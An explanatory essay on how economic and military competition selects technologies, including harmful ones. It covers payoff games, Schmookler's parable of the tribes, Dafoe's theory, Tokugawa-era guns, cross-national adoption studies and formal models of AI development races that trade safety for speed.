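# How market and military competition select technologies, and why the winners can be harmful

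## What it means for competition to choose a technology

Firms compete for customers and states compete for security, and both kinds of competition affect which technologies spread. A factory with a cheaper process can undersell its rivals, and an army with better rifles tends to beat one with worse rifles. Over time the cheaper process and the better rifle become common, because those without them go out of business, lose wars, or copy the winners. Selection here means that some technologies spread and others disappear because of how their users fare against rivals. The selection pressure is the feature of the surroundings that determines which ones spread, such as the need to make a profit or win wars.

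Competition spreads technologies that help their users win, whether or not those technologies do good. Often they do both. A cheaper and better refrigerator makes money for its maker and also improves the lives of the people who buy it. But a harmful technology can also spread if it helps its users win, even though nobody, including those users, wants the world that results. The writer Andrew Schmookler and the political scientist Allan Dafoe have each built a theory of history on versions of this idea.

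### Results instead of judgement

*Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (Alchian, 1950) gives a simple example. Thousands of travellers set out from Chicago, each picking a road at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so before long the only travellers still moving are on that road. They picked it by luck, though an observer might call them wise. If the petrol were moved to a different road, the travellers stranded there would start moving again, and the pattern of traffic would change although no traveller had changed course.

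For competition to select a technology, people only need to try different ones, and some condition, such as profit or military victory, has to keep a few of them in use. Nobody has to compare the options, consider where each would lead and whom it would affect, and choose the best, as they would if they were choosing by judgement. A technology can therefore spread whether its long-term effects are good or disastrous, and its spread will look the same in both cases until the harm occurs.

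Firms need profit to survive, and Alchian stresses that a firm needs only to do better than its actual competitors, not to meet any absolute standard. Luck matters too, so long survival is weak evidence of merit. Alchian uses an example from the mathematician Borel in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day, and each pair stops when both players have won the same number of tosses. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing.

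Real firms and governments plan, imitate and sometimes refuse a technology, so their choices are not random. Restraint means not developing, deploying or using a technology even though doing so would bring an advantage. A competitor that shows restraint, however good its reason, gives up that advantage to any rival that does not. If the advantage is big enough, the restrained competitor shrinks or disappears, and its reason then has little or no influence on which technologies are used.

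### Four ways a winner can do harm

The simplest case is a technology that harms people who do not make, sell or use it. This harm is called an external cost, which the San Francisco Fed's *What is the difference between private and social costs* (2002) describes as the difference between private costs and the total cost to society. Suppose a dyeing process saves a mill £10 on each roll of cloth and does £15 of damage to a fishery downstream. Society loses £5 a roll, but the mill gains £10, and a mill that refuses the process must compete with rivals whose cloth costs £10 less a roll to make. As a result, firms produce too much of whatever causes the harm, as Helbling explains in *Externalities* (2017). The economist Pigou proposed a tax equal to the harm. At £15 a roll, it would leave the mill £5 worse off with the process than without it.

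Buyers can also be the victims, if they cannot see the harm or cannot resist it. The blogger Scott Alexander imagined coffee plantations that discover a pesticide that raises yields but makes customers ill. The customers do not know, the government has not yet responded, and growers who spray can undersell those who don't. Informing buyers would help here but not in the fishery example, since a person buying cloth may know about the dead fish and still prefer the cheaper roll. Information also helps less when buyers know about the harm but can't easily stop, as with nicotine. Zvi's *Moloch Hasn't Won* quotes the coffee example to argue against the pessimism it tends to produce. Competition is usually less complete than the example requires, and a grower with some profit to spare can afford not to use the pesticide.

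Sometimes a technology does harm because its advantage cancels out once both sides have it. A British army memo of 1903, reprinted in Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), considered whether to build a railway towards Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Britain would gain if only it built, and would be much worse off if only Russia did. If both built, the British would "have spent a good deal of money and be no better off". The memo favoured building. Jervis points out that it never mentioned the possibility of neither side building, which strongly biased the analysis. Alexander's 2014 essay *Meditations on Moloch*, quoted on the Alignment Forum's *Moloch* page, describes the general pattern. Competitors who sacrifice some other value for an edge prosper, and those who refuse die out. Eventually everyone has about the same relative position as before but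 is worse off in absolute terms. When the technology is a weapon, the competitors are left with added danger as well as the expense.

Firms can also adopt a technology that carries a small chance of disaster, because each bears only a fraction of the expected harm it causes. Suppose there are a hundred firms. Adopting the technology is worth 5 to the adopter, and each adoption adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident that would cost every firm 100. One adoption does 10 of expected harm in total (0.001 × 100 × 100), but the adopter's own share is only 0.1, so it adopts. When all hundred firms do the same, the chance of an accident is nearly 10 per cent, and each firm has gained 5 but expects to lose about 9.5. Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, shows that if the private gain and the total harm are fixed and each of N actors bears about 1/N of the harm, the temptation to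 adopt grows with N.

Goodwill may not solve this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) describes a lakeside community where one more can of rubbish has no perceptible effect on the water. Even a resident who cares about everyone equally can argue that their can makes no difference, and the lake fills with rubbish if enough residents act on that argument.

Some useful technologies also go undeveloped because nobody has a commercial reason to develop them, so the absence of a technology is poor evidence that it would have been useless. A firm that spends £10 million on research may produce knowledge worth £30 million to the world but recover only £6 million itself, so it is rational for the firm not to do the research. Helbling notes that patents let firms capture more of the return, but that property rights are much harder to assign in basic research, which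 may need subsidy.

### Two payoff tables

How hard restraint is to sustain depends on what each side wants to do given its rival's choice, and small differences in the payoffs matter a lot. In the tables below, A and B are two firms or two states deciding whether to adopt a harmful technology. Each cell lists A's payoff first, and higher payoffs are better.

A prisoner's dilemma is a game in which each side does better by defecting, no matter what the other does, even though both prefer mutual restraint to mutual defection. Here, defecting means adopting the technology.

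| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains | B adopts |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **A adopts** | 5, 0 | 3, 3 |

If B restrains, A gets 4 by restraining and 5 by adopting. If B adopts, A gets 0 by restraining and 3 by adopting. A should therefore adopt whatever B does. B faces the same payoffs, so both adopt and get 3 each, when both could have had 4 by restraining. Talking does not help, because each side would get more by breaking a promise to restrain, even if it were certain that the other would keep its promise.

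In an assurance game, each side prefers restraint if and only if it expects the other to show restraint too. The table below uses numbers from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy and differs from the previous table only in the payoff for adopting alone, which falls from 5 to 3.

| Assurance game | B restrains | B adopts |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A adopts** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

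Now if B restrains, A prefers to restrain as well, for 4 instead of 3. If B adopts, A still prefers to adopt. Mutual restraint and mutual adoption are both stable, but both sides prefer mutual restraint. This game is called the stag hunt, after Rousseau's hunters, who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. A's choice depends on the probability *p* it assigns to B restraining. Restraining is worth 4*p* on average and adopting is worth 3 for certain, so A restrains only if *p* is above three-quarters. If A has no idea what B will do and therefore puts the odds at even, it adopts. Mistrust can thus lead both sides to adopt even when both would prefer mutual restraint.

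The two games need different remedies. In the assurance game, each side only needs to become confident that the other will show restraint, through inspections, open communication or a record of good behaviour. In the prisoner's dilemma, somebody has to change the payoffs, for example an authority that fines adopters. A fine of less than 1 doesn't change either side's best choice. A fine between 1 and 3 turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, because adopting against a restrained rival now yields less than the 4 that each side gets from mutual restraint. A fine above 3 makes restraint the best choice whatever the rival does.

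Rivals who compete repeatedly can sometimes enforce restraint themselves. Each side can hold back until it catches the other adopting the technology, then adopt it permanently. A cheater then gains 1 in the current round and, if caught, loses 1 in every later round. Dasdan proves a condition for when this threat works. If cheating is always detected, restraint is worthwhile as long as each side values the next round at least half as much as the current one. If each act of cheating has only a one-in-four chance of being detected, each side must value the next round at least four-fifths as much. This is why verification, meaning checks that a rival is keeping an agreement, matters so much where no authority can levy fines.

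A race is a contest in which being ahead of a rival brings a large gain, so a competitor may give up some safety to move faster. In the tables, this gain appears as a large payoff for adopting alone, which makes an assurance game more like a prisoner's dilemma. Researchers use formal race models to calculate how much danger competitors accept under these conditions.

A contest's payoffs are easy to misjudge. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, follows the usual practice of treating races for AI capability as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. But *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds that even a contest for superintelligence between two states can become an assurance game if both consider losing control of it bad enough, since that disaster would harm the developer as well as the rival.

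Neither table covers the case in which both players prefer mutual unsafety to mutual safety. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game with this feature. In each round, two unsafe players get 2 each and two safe players get 1 each. If only one player is unsafe, that player gets 2.4 and the safe one gets 0.6. Acting unsafely is better whatever the rival does, and mutual unsafety is better for both, so these payoffs create no dilemma. Game theorists call this Deadlock. The dilemma appears when the risk of ruin that builds up over the whole race is included. Two players who are always safe expect a total of 59, while two who are always unsafe expect 68 times their chance of avoiding ruin, which falls below 59 when the risk passes about 13 per cent. Someone who thinks racing is good for everyone and someone who thinks it is a trap may therefore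 agree on the logic and disagree only about the size of the risk.

### The security dilemma

A security dilemma arises when one state's efforts to make itself safer make another less safe, and so prompt a response. Jervis notes that a householder can bar the windows without endangering others, but states have fewer measures of that sort. Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy able to do so could also raid coasts and cut off colonies. When Germany began building a powerful fleet before the First World War, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, objected that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory would bring Britain closer to Berlin. Jervis thinks Grey was half right. Germany did mean to use its fleet against Britain, but German trade and colonies were already vulnerable to the British fleet.

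Either payoff table can describe a security dilemma, since a state may want to arm whatever its rival does, or only when it expects the rival to arm. Jervis argues that the strongest driver is the fear of exploitation, which is the 0 that a side receives for restraining alone. That payoff is higher for a large state that could absorb a rival's cheating and respond later. If it rises from 0 to 2 in the assurance game, the confidence A needs that B will restrain falls from three-quarters to a half.

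*The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* argues that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually inadequate models of international conflict, and that a security dilemma need not have the consequences people ascribe to it. That seems a good reason to check the payoffs in each case. It is less of a reason to stop distinguishing between the two games, because a government that mistakes a prisoner's dilemma for a stag hunt will rely on trust where it needs enforcement.

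### Not a case against technology, nor a story about poor foresight

Competition favours whatever gives competitors an advantage, and this can also be good for people. When customers can judge a product and bear all its expense and harm themselves, the products that succeed are often the ones that help them. A tax, a warning label or a treaty can work like moving the petrol in Alchian's example, changing which technology spreads among the same people with the same motives.

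The claim also differs from the more familiar one that people fail to foresee harm. They often do fail, but the prisoner's dilemma does not depend on it. Both sides can read every number in the table, predict that they will end up with 3 each, and adopt anyway. In Dasdan's phrase, the actors "are not making mistakes". If ignorance is the cause, use should fall once users learn of the harm, but if competition is the cause, use should continue even after everyone knows, until the incentives change. The coffee growers are a mixed case because the pesticide is profitable only because the buyers are ignorant, but the growers may know exactly what they are spraying.

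## The argument that rivalry, not preference, shapes technology

### The parable of the tribes

Schmookler (1984), in *The Parable of the Tribes*, asks the reader to imagine a group of tribes living within reach of one another. They can all live in peace if they all choose to. But if one tribe wants to expand and is strong enough to try, Schmookler thinks a threatened neighbour has four possible fates. The aggressor may destroy it and take its land, or conquer it and remake its society to serve the new rulers. The neighbour may abandon its territory and flee somewhere remote and poor. Or it may defend itself successfully, but only by matching the aggressor's weapons and organisation, which makes it more like the aggressor.

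A peaceful tribe threatened by an aggressive one may be destroyed, be absorbed, withdraw, or imitate the aggressor. In every case the methods of the powerful spread, because the first three outcomes leave the aggressor with more land and the fourth turns a peaceful tribe into an armed one.

Peace requires every tribe to choose it, because any one tribe can force all the others to prepare for war. Peace therefore becomes less likely as the number of tribes grows. If each tribe has a 95 per cent chance of being peaceful, independently of the rest, the chance that all of them are peaceful is about 36 per cent for twenty tribes and less than 1 per cent for a hundred. The parable's conclusion thus holds even if nearly everyone is peaceful, and Schmookler blames people's circumstances more than their nature.

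He dates the trouble to farming, which began about ten thousand years ago. Hunter-gatherers lived on what nature supplied, which kept their bands small and fairly similar to one another. Farming removed that limit, and societies grew until they ran into each other. A growing society then had to either let hunger and disease hold its numbers down or take land from its neighbours. No higher authority could prevent this, so some societies took the land. Farming also allowed societies to differ much more than before, and selection has little effect when all the candidates are alike.

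This process selects more than weapons. Schmookler thinks a society's power also depends on its leadership, its economy, its beliefs and its willingness to exploit nature. Ironworkers displace people who have only copper, riders displace people on foot, and centrally led societies displace looser ones. The power a society needs to compete also keeps rising. An army strong enough for ancient Rome would not be strong enough for a weak country today.

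Schmookler's argument doesn't require people to care mainly about power. His analogy is with the moths of industrial Britain, which became darker over many generations because predators could easily spot pale moths against the soot. Darkness did not become the purpose of a moth's life, or affect how it flew or what it ate. He also accepts that selection can be slow and leaves particular events open. Weak societies can survive beside strong ones for centuries, and a wise or foolish leader can change a people's history. He argues only that the overall trend towards more power is inevitable.

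### Why Schmookler thinks free choice is not enough

Schmookler contrasts his theory with what he calls the commonsense view, that people try things out and keep what suits them. His example is cooking. People taste the plants around them, remember which are good and which are poisonous, and swap ingredients and recipes with their neighbours, and over time everyone eats better. He accepts that a lot of culture develops this way, including pottery, telephone service and vaccination.

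But if choice explained the whole course of civilisation, Schmookler argues, life should have improved much more consistently than it did. The early civilisations built their monuments with slaves whose ancestors had been free. Drawing on the anthropology of his time, he thinks that hunter-gatherers worked fairly little, had close relationships and lived with little coercion or inequality. He finds civilisation absurdly elaborate for its modest benefit, if people designed it to meet their needs.

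Schmookler agrees that bad choices explain some of the damage. Smokers keep smoking, and farmers irrigate dry land without knowing that irrigation will eventually fill the soil with salt. But he thinks the people of the past were too intelligent and resourceful for mistakes to explain most of the damage. He concludes that some other force must have pushed civilisation off course, and proposes selection for power.

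This seems like the weakest step in the book. "Too resourceful" is an impression, and mistakes and rivalry with other societies are not the only possible explanations. A pharaoh who ordered a pyramid presumably got what he wanted, and the labourers suffered because he could force them to work, whether or not Egypt had dangerous neighbours. Schmookler discusses power struggles inside societies and treats them as a smaller version of the parable. But a theory that covers conquest, class rule and dictatorship is hard to prove wrong, particularly if survival is the only evidence of power.

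He also concedes that, although the major changes in human society have increased competitive power, many of them also helped people to achieve other things. Iron, for example, makes both swords and ploughs, so its spread fits both the theory that people chose it and the theory that their rivals left them no choice. The same difficulty affects the rest of this debate. Telling the two theories apart requires finding places or periods in which rivalry was unusually weak or strong, and seeing whether technology developed differently there.

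### Dafoe's conditions

Allan Dafoe put the argument in a form that can be tested this way. His 2015 article defends a version of technological determinism, a family of views that technology develops partly by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. Most scholars use the term as an insult, but Dafoe thought it could be a respectable claim if someone supplied a mechanism, and he proposed competition. His theory, military-economic adaptationism, holds that strong military or economic competition pushes societies towards the technologies and institutions that succeed in it.

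The theory applies only when competition is intense and long-lasting, technology makes new social or technical arrangements possible, and some of those arrangements give their users a military or economic advantage. If competition is mild or brief, a society with outdated weapons survives anyway. If technology doesn't change, competition has no new arrangements to select. If a new arrangement gives no advantage, as with a new style of music, people can choose whether to adopt it.

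When all the conditions hold, the advantageous arrangements should spread in the long run, whoever invented them and whether or not people like them. Societies that face the same rivals should become more alike, even if they began with different values. A society that escapes competition should be freer to ignore what competition rewards, at least until competition returns.

Governments try to predict which technologies will win wars, because finding out by losing one is slow and expensive. This is an example of vicarious selection, which means adopting what one expects competition to reward before competition has tested it. Schmookler made the same point when he remarked that moths with human intelligence would have looked for ways to darken themselves.

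Dafoe's example is the British electricity supply. Before the First World War, Britain had many small local networks with different voltages and frequencies. Engineers knew that large, connected systems were more efficient, but local authorities wanted to keep control of their own supply, and the political system mostly allowed this. The war then created a huge demand for power to make munitions, and the government pushed suppliers to connect their networks and build bigger stations. The fear of losing the war overrode a preference that had survived decades of engineering advice. Some of the old resistance returned after the war, and Parliament did not set up a body to build a national grid until 1926.

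Vicarious selection makes the theory more plausible, because states rarely disappear but often copy each other's weapons. It also makes the theory harder to test, because people may adopt a technology in the name of competition even if competition would never have rewarded it. A government may misjudge what competition rewards and spend a fortune on something useless. Or a minister who wants a project for other reasons may say that a rival makes it necessary, because that is persuasive.

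### Japan without rivals

Japan is a good test of the first condition because competition there was intense, nearly stopped for more than two hundred years, and then returned.

In the sixteenth century, Japanese warlords were fighting for control of the country. According to the traditional account, Portuguese travellers brought matchlock guns to the island of Tanegashima in 1543, though some historians think guns arrived earlier through Asian traders and pirates. Japanese smiths were making copies within about two years. By the 1590s, when Japan invaded Korea, roughly three in ten of its soldiers belonged to firearm units.

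The Tokugawa family won the civil wars and ruled from 1603 to 1868. Their government, the shogunate, tried to prevent another war. In 1607 it made Nagahama the only authorised centre for making guns and gunpowder. It later paid the gunsmiths a stipend whether or not they made any guns, so that they would not look for other customers. It required regional lords to spend long periods in the capital, at great expense, and to leave their wives and heirs there as hostages. In the 1630s it cut most of Japan's ties with the outside world. The lords kept their armies but could no longer easily use them to compete.

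What happened to the guns is disputed. Noel Perrin, an English professor at Dartmouth College, argued in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) that the Japanese abandoned them and went back to the sword. Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *a giant step back* (1979) gives what was probably the main reason in Perrin's account. Samurai had spent their careers mastering the sword, the spear and the bow, and hated the idea that a peasant with a little training and a matchlock could kill them. If Perrin were right, Japan would be a case of people rejecting a superior weapon because they disliked what it did to their society.

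Historians of Japan mostly reject the claim that the country gave up guns. Enomoto (2018) reviews their work in *Giving Up the Gun?* and finds that guns remained common, especially in villages, where people used them to hunt and to drive animals away from crops. In 1687 the peasants of the Matsumoto domain had more than 1,000 guns, while its warriors had 200. On Shiiba mountain, 955 households had 436 guns in 1745, and 586 by 1836. Even after a large peasant revolt in 1637–38, a new lord gave confiscated guns back to the villagers. Estimates for the whole country run to 150,000 or 200,000 guns. Samurai didn't despise guns either. They founded schools of marksmanship and wrote scrolls about it, and the first Tokugawa shogun had a reputation as a sharpshooter.

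People largely stopped shooting at each other. Enomoto describes an informal understanding between lords and villagers that neither would use guns against the other, and when villagers took guns to a protest, they fired them only as signals. Fear helped maintain this restraint. An ordinance of 1610 set death as the penalty for everyone in a village that fought over land or water with bows, spears or guns. This looks a lot like a prisoner's dilemma with a severe penalty added for defecting, and it shows that people can keep a technology while giving up its most dangerous use.

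So Perrin's version fails, but Dafoe's theory doesn't require the Japanese to have given up their guns. It predicts that without rivals they would have little reason to improve them, and that does seem to be what happened. MLIT's *Guns in Early Modern Japan* notes that the matchlock was the only handheld firearm in Japan until 1854. By then Western armies had moved on to flintlocks and then percussion caps. The Japanese had known about flintlocks since 1643, so ignorance doesn't explain this. A Dutch captain gave one to the shogun in 1721, but flintlocks remained gifts and curiosities.

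In 1853 the United States sent warships to demand that Japan open its ports. The shogunate, which had spent two centuries keeping the lords weak, had to let them rearm to defend the country. By 1861 there were plans to make 2,000 rifles. In 1868 Satsuma and Chōshū, two of the regional powers that the shogunate had always distrusted, helped overthrow it.

The timing fits the theory well, though not perfectly. The city of Sakai still produced 3,883 guns in 1653, half a century after unification, when villages wanted licensed guns for farming. Only later did production fall to about 500 a year or fewer. It is also hard to separate the effect of having no rivals from that of the shogunate's rules, which discouraged invention even among people who might have wanted better guns. But the shogunate could impose those rules only because it had beaten its rivals at home and faced no serious threat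 from abroad. That it took a conqueror to stop the competition fits Schmookler's view that only government can restrain power for the sake of other values. Japan is a single case, famous because it was unusual, so surveys of abandoned technologies are a better guide to how often restraint lasts.

### The constructivist objection

Many historians and sociologists of technology would object to this whole approach. Social constructivists argue that people decide what a technology is for and how it develops, and that different groups can turn the same device into different things. The Japanese matchlock is a good example for them because physics and military usefulness don't explain its role in villages or in lords' processions. In a village it was a farm tool that nominally belonged to the local lord. Villagers decided which of their neighbours could be trusted with it, and in one case they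 took a gun away from a man they considered selfish. In a lord's procession, the same sort of gun, with a decorated case, was a mark of rank.

Dafoe argues that both sides can be right, depending on the scale. In a single village or workshop, over a few years, an observer sees people arguing, bargaining and choosing. Across many societies and several centuries, most of those choices cancel out or disappear, leaving whatever competition rewarded. He treats constructivism and his own theory as special cases of a more general one, in which technologies vary and something selects among them, such as war or the tastes of their users. Other writers have applied similar reasoning to AI systems.

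This answer is reasonable, but it weakens the theory more than it might seem to. Two centuries is a short time in Schmookler's history of civilisation, but it spans about eight generations. If selection takes that long, a society can benefit from a choice for the lifetime of everyone then alive, even if competition would eventually select against it. Competition may also leave several options open. As Alchian pointed out about firms, a competitor only has to do better than its actual rivals, so two quite different arrangements can both survive if both are good enough. The theory is most useful where the advantage is large and the rivals are close behind.

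### Weapons over ten thousand years

Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues (2021) went beyond single cases in *Rise of the war machines*, using Seshat, a database of past societies. They followed the societies that occupied 35 regions around the world, each roughly 100 kilometres across, over almost 10,000 years, up to the Industrial Revolution. For each century, they recorded which of 46 military technologies a society used, including metals, armour, projectiles, animals and fortifications, and combined these into a score. The 373 societies range from independent villages to empires.

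They then asked what predicted a region's score a century later. Some candidates were features of the society itself, such as its population, territory, government and infrastructure. Others were external, such as the total human population, whether iron and cavalry had reached the region, and its distance from the Silk Routes linking East and West Eurasia.

The wider world mattered more than the society's own features. World population, closeness to the Silk Routes, and iron and cavalry all predicted better weapons later. So did having a language related to those of well-armed societies and, less reliably, productive farmland. Neither the size of a society nor the sophistication of its institutions had a detectable effect. The full model explains 96 per cent of the variation, but much of that comes from the resemblance between a region's weapons and those it had a century earlier. Without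 that and similar terms, the other predictors explain 72 per cent.

The result for iron and cavalry fits the parable particularly well. Nomads on the Eurasian steppe learned to fight on horseback with powerful bows and iron-tipped arrows. The farming societies to their south then had to respond with better armour, crossbows, fortifications and cavalry of their own, which is what Schmookler meant by imitation. Arabia is another example. Its societies were still fairly small in about 300 CE, when trade drew them closer to the Roman and Persian empires and they adopted much of the military technology that other parts of Eurasia already had.

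The trouble is that a region near the Silk Routes had more enemies and also heard about more inventions, and the study can't separate the two. Turchin and colleagues did not measure how intense warfare was, and say that future work should. Part of their result also has an explanation that doesn't involve rivalry. In a model they take from earlier researchers, technology grows at the rate

d*T*/d*t* = *kNT*,

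where *T* is the existing level of technology, *N* is the number of people in the world and *k* is a constant. More people means more inventors, and more existing technology gives them more to build on. World population would then predict better weapons even if nobody felt threatened.

The study has two other limits that matter for Schmookler's argument. It cannot yet distinguish regions that copied a technology from regions where a conqueror brought it, so it doesn't show how much of the spread came from imitation and how much from destruction and absorption. It also measured the size and complexity of societies, but not their people's preferences. It is strong evidence that a society's neighbours and trading partners mattered more than its own scale, but only indirect evidence that they mattered more than its people's preferences.

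### When rivals make governments say yes

Milner and Solstad come closer to measuring rivalry itself in *Technological Change and the International System*. They studied how quickly nearly 160 countries adopted twenty major technologies, such as railways, telephones, electricity and tractors, between 1820 and 2008. They wanted to know why many countries adopt many technologies quickly in some periods and slowly in others.

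Their explanation starts from the fact that firms that have invested in an old technology lobby against the new one, and governments often give them what they want. In their formal model, a government decides how much to support a new technology, while firms reward it for giving less support and consumers reward it for giving more. The country may then get into a dispute with a rival of uncertain strength. If the two sides are closely matched, both escalate, and better technology raises the chance of winning. If one is much stronger, the weaker side backs down.

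Better technology is most valuable when many possible rivals are of similar strength, because a small improvement is then more likely to change the outcome. In the model, the defensive value of a small improvement is proportional to *p*/*γ*, where *p* is the chance of a dispute and *γ* is the range over which rivals' strengths vary. Halving that range doubles the value and makes the government more willing to refuse firms the protection they want.

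To test this, Milner and Solstad measured how concentrated power was each year, using countries' shares of the world's population, military spending, soldiers, energy use, and iron and steel. When power was one standard deviation less concentrated than average, use of the technologies grew by about 5.6 per cent a year instead of 4.26 per cent, or about 31 per cent faster. Changes in concentration also helped to predict later changes in adoption, but not the other way round. When they left televisions and cash machines, which are little help in a conflict, out of the analysis, the effect grew by about 20 per cent, as one would expect if governments were thinking about security.

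The main analysis has more than 80,000 observations, but the evidence is more limited than that number implies. Its measure of how concentrated power is has the same value for every country in a given year, so there are only 188 yearly values, and neighbouring years are similar. Anything else that rose and fell over the same decades could produce a similar pattern. The researchers checked many possibilities, including the pace of invention, the spread of democracy and adoption in nearby countries, and the result held, but two centuries contain only a few big swings in the balance of power.

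Their account of Swedish railways shows a government changing its mind. For more than 25 years parliament had rejected proposals to fund railways. Large landowners feared that industrialisation would weaken their political position, and some opponents warned that trains would spread cholera. Private investors had tried and failed. Then the Crimean War broke out in October 1853, and foreign policy dominated the parliamentary session that opened the next month. Johan August Gripenstedt, who later became finance minister, compared railways to fortifications, and parliament soon agreed to pay for them. By the early 1870s almost 15 per cent of government revenue went on building them.

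Gripenstedt may have wanted railways anyway and found defence a convenient argument, which is again the problem with vicarious selection. Even so, the argument worked in the session of 1853–54. The railways' military usefulness was already well known by then, but people had become more worried.

The Swedish case also fits poorly with reading Schmookler as saying that rivalry overrides humane preferences. The preference that rivalry overrode there belonged largely to landowners protecting their own position, and the technology it imposed cut freight rates by more than half. Competition among states can overcome resistance from people who profit from the status quo. Milner and Solstad found that being at war had no clear effect on technology adoption and that civil war slowed it, so pressure from rivals may bring much of the benefit without the fighting. Similarly, research they cite found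 that industries in which a few companies take most of the revenue adopt new technologies more slowly than industries with more evenly matched competitors.

Peaceful competition of this kind has driven a great deal of human progress through the same mechanism that spreads weapons. A firm that offers a cheaper tractor forces its rivals to match it, much as the aggressive tribe forces its neighbours to arm. Farmers benefit because tractor makers win by pleasing them, whereas tribes win by being better at killing their rivals. Whether rivalry helps people therefore depends on the selection pressure, and Schmookler's argument is strongest when rivals win by doing harm.

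### Whether military competition is still strong enough

Dafoe warned in 2015 that military competition was weaker than it had been for most of history, so his theory might describe the past better than the present. That was a natural view at the time. The great powers had not fought each other directly for decades, and hardly any states had disappeared through conquest since 1945, so a government with mediocre weapons could expect to survive.

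The caveat now looks weaker in some respects. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 was an attempt to subdue a whole country by force, and European governments responded by raising their military budgets. The two armies have copied each other's drones and countermeasures within months, a clear case of imitation under threat. Economic competition never eased in the same way, and firms still go bankrupt when they fall too far behind.

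Milner and Solstad's measure does not establish how strong competitive pressure is now, because their data end in 2008 and the measure can miss intense competition between two dominant powers. It classifies the Cold War as a period of high concentration, and therefore of low competition for most countries, yet the United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons in those years as they competed with each other.

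Dafoe's caveat still holds for conquest, which remains rare. Destruction, absorption and withdrawal, three of the four fates in the parable, seldom happen to whole states any more, so most military technology now spreads because governments imitate what they fear. That probably leaves more room for choice than Schmookler allowed. Unlike a tribe that has already lost its land, a government arming because of what it expects a rival to do can change course if it gets better information about the rival, or a way to check that the rival is holding back too.

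## When a race makes competitors accept more danger

Better information about a rival can make a contest less dangerous or more so. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman reached this conclusion in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), using a small model of teams competing to build the first powerful AI. A journal published the model in 2016, and it became the starting point for much of the formal work on races in which competitors can trade safety for speed.

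### Safety as the price of speed

Each team in the model has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A winner that chose a safety level of 0.7 has a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

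Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. If one team succeeds, the others get 1 − *e*, where *e* is their enmity towards the winner. A team doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0, and finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. All *n* teams then choose the same safety level, *s*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/μ, and winning is worth *se* more to it than losing. On the other side, it has added *ε* to the chance of disaster if it wins, which costs it *ε*/*n* on average. The gain and the cost balance when

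*s* = μ/(*en*),

and if this comes to more than 1, every team chooses complete safety. More teams mean less safety, because a team that will probably lose anyway gives up little by being reckless. More enmity also means less safety. Safety rises when capability matters more, since skipping precautions then does less to change who wins.

Armstrong and his co-authors also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table gives the chance of disaster, calculated from their formulas, when μ is 2, which means the largest possible gap in capability between teams is twice the head start a team can gain by abandoning all precautions.

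| What each team knows | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 20% | 60% |
| Only its own | 19% | 33% | 44% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 23% | 42% | 45% | 67% |

Knowledge does harm here because some teams learn that they need to gamble. A team that knows it is weak has little chance of winning unless it cuts its precautions. When everyone's capability is public, the danger comes from close contests, because the leader can only be as safe as its lead allows. If enmity is 1 and the leader is 0.3 ahead, it chooses a safety level of 0.3, because at any higher level the runner-up would gain by undercutting it. The more capable team then wins, with a 70 per cent chance of disaster.

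There are exceptions. When enmity is low and capability matters little, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge, though complete ignorance is still safest. Extra teams can also reduce the danger when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one. With an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3 per cent to about 1.3 per cent.

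In this model, the harmful information is about how capable the rivals are. Each team chooses its level of safety once, without seeing what the others choose, so the model can't represent a team that holds back because it can check that its rivals are doing the same. The model is therefore not an argument against verification.

### Leaders and laggards

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, found that whether a race is most dangerous when the competitors are level depends on how much they hate losing to each other and on how capable the one behind is.

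In their model, two states gain knowledge of a technology at random over time. In each period a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A state has a reason to wait, because it can deploy the technology without risk once it fully masters it. The powerful version is more likely to win the contest and also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. President Eisenhower faced a choice of this kind when he let American commanders in Europe respond to a Soviet invasion with nuclear weapons without first asking him. This made it easier to stop an invasion quickly, and he knew it also made an unintended nuclear war more likely.

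The laggard waits if enmity is moderate or if its technology is too poor to give it much chance of winning. If it catches up, the danger rises, because both states have something worth deploying. If enmity is high and the laggard has a decent chance of winning with what it has, it gambles on a technology it barely understands. Catching up makes this kind of laggard more careful, because it can get the same performance from a version it understands better. The leader may also deploy sooner when it faces a reckless laggard, partly to end the contest before the laggard causes a disaster.

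Under some conditions, whether both states can wait until the technology is safe depends on enmity multiplied by the chance that the basic version settles the contest when a state tries it. They can wait if this product is less than twice the disaster risk of a careful deployment. Suppose a careful deployment has a 1 per cent chance of disaster and one attempt in eight settles the contest. Both states then wait only if enmity is below 0.16, so only fairly friendly rivals eliminate the danger completely. Somewhat above that level, a tie between the states is more dangerous than a gap, but at high enmity a gap is more dangerous.

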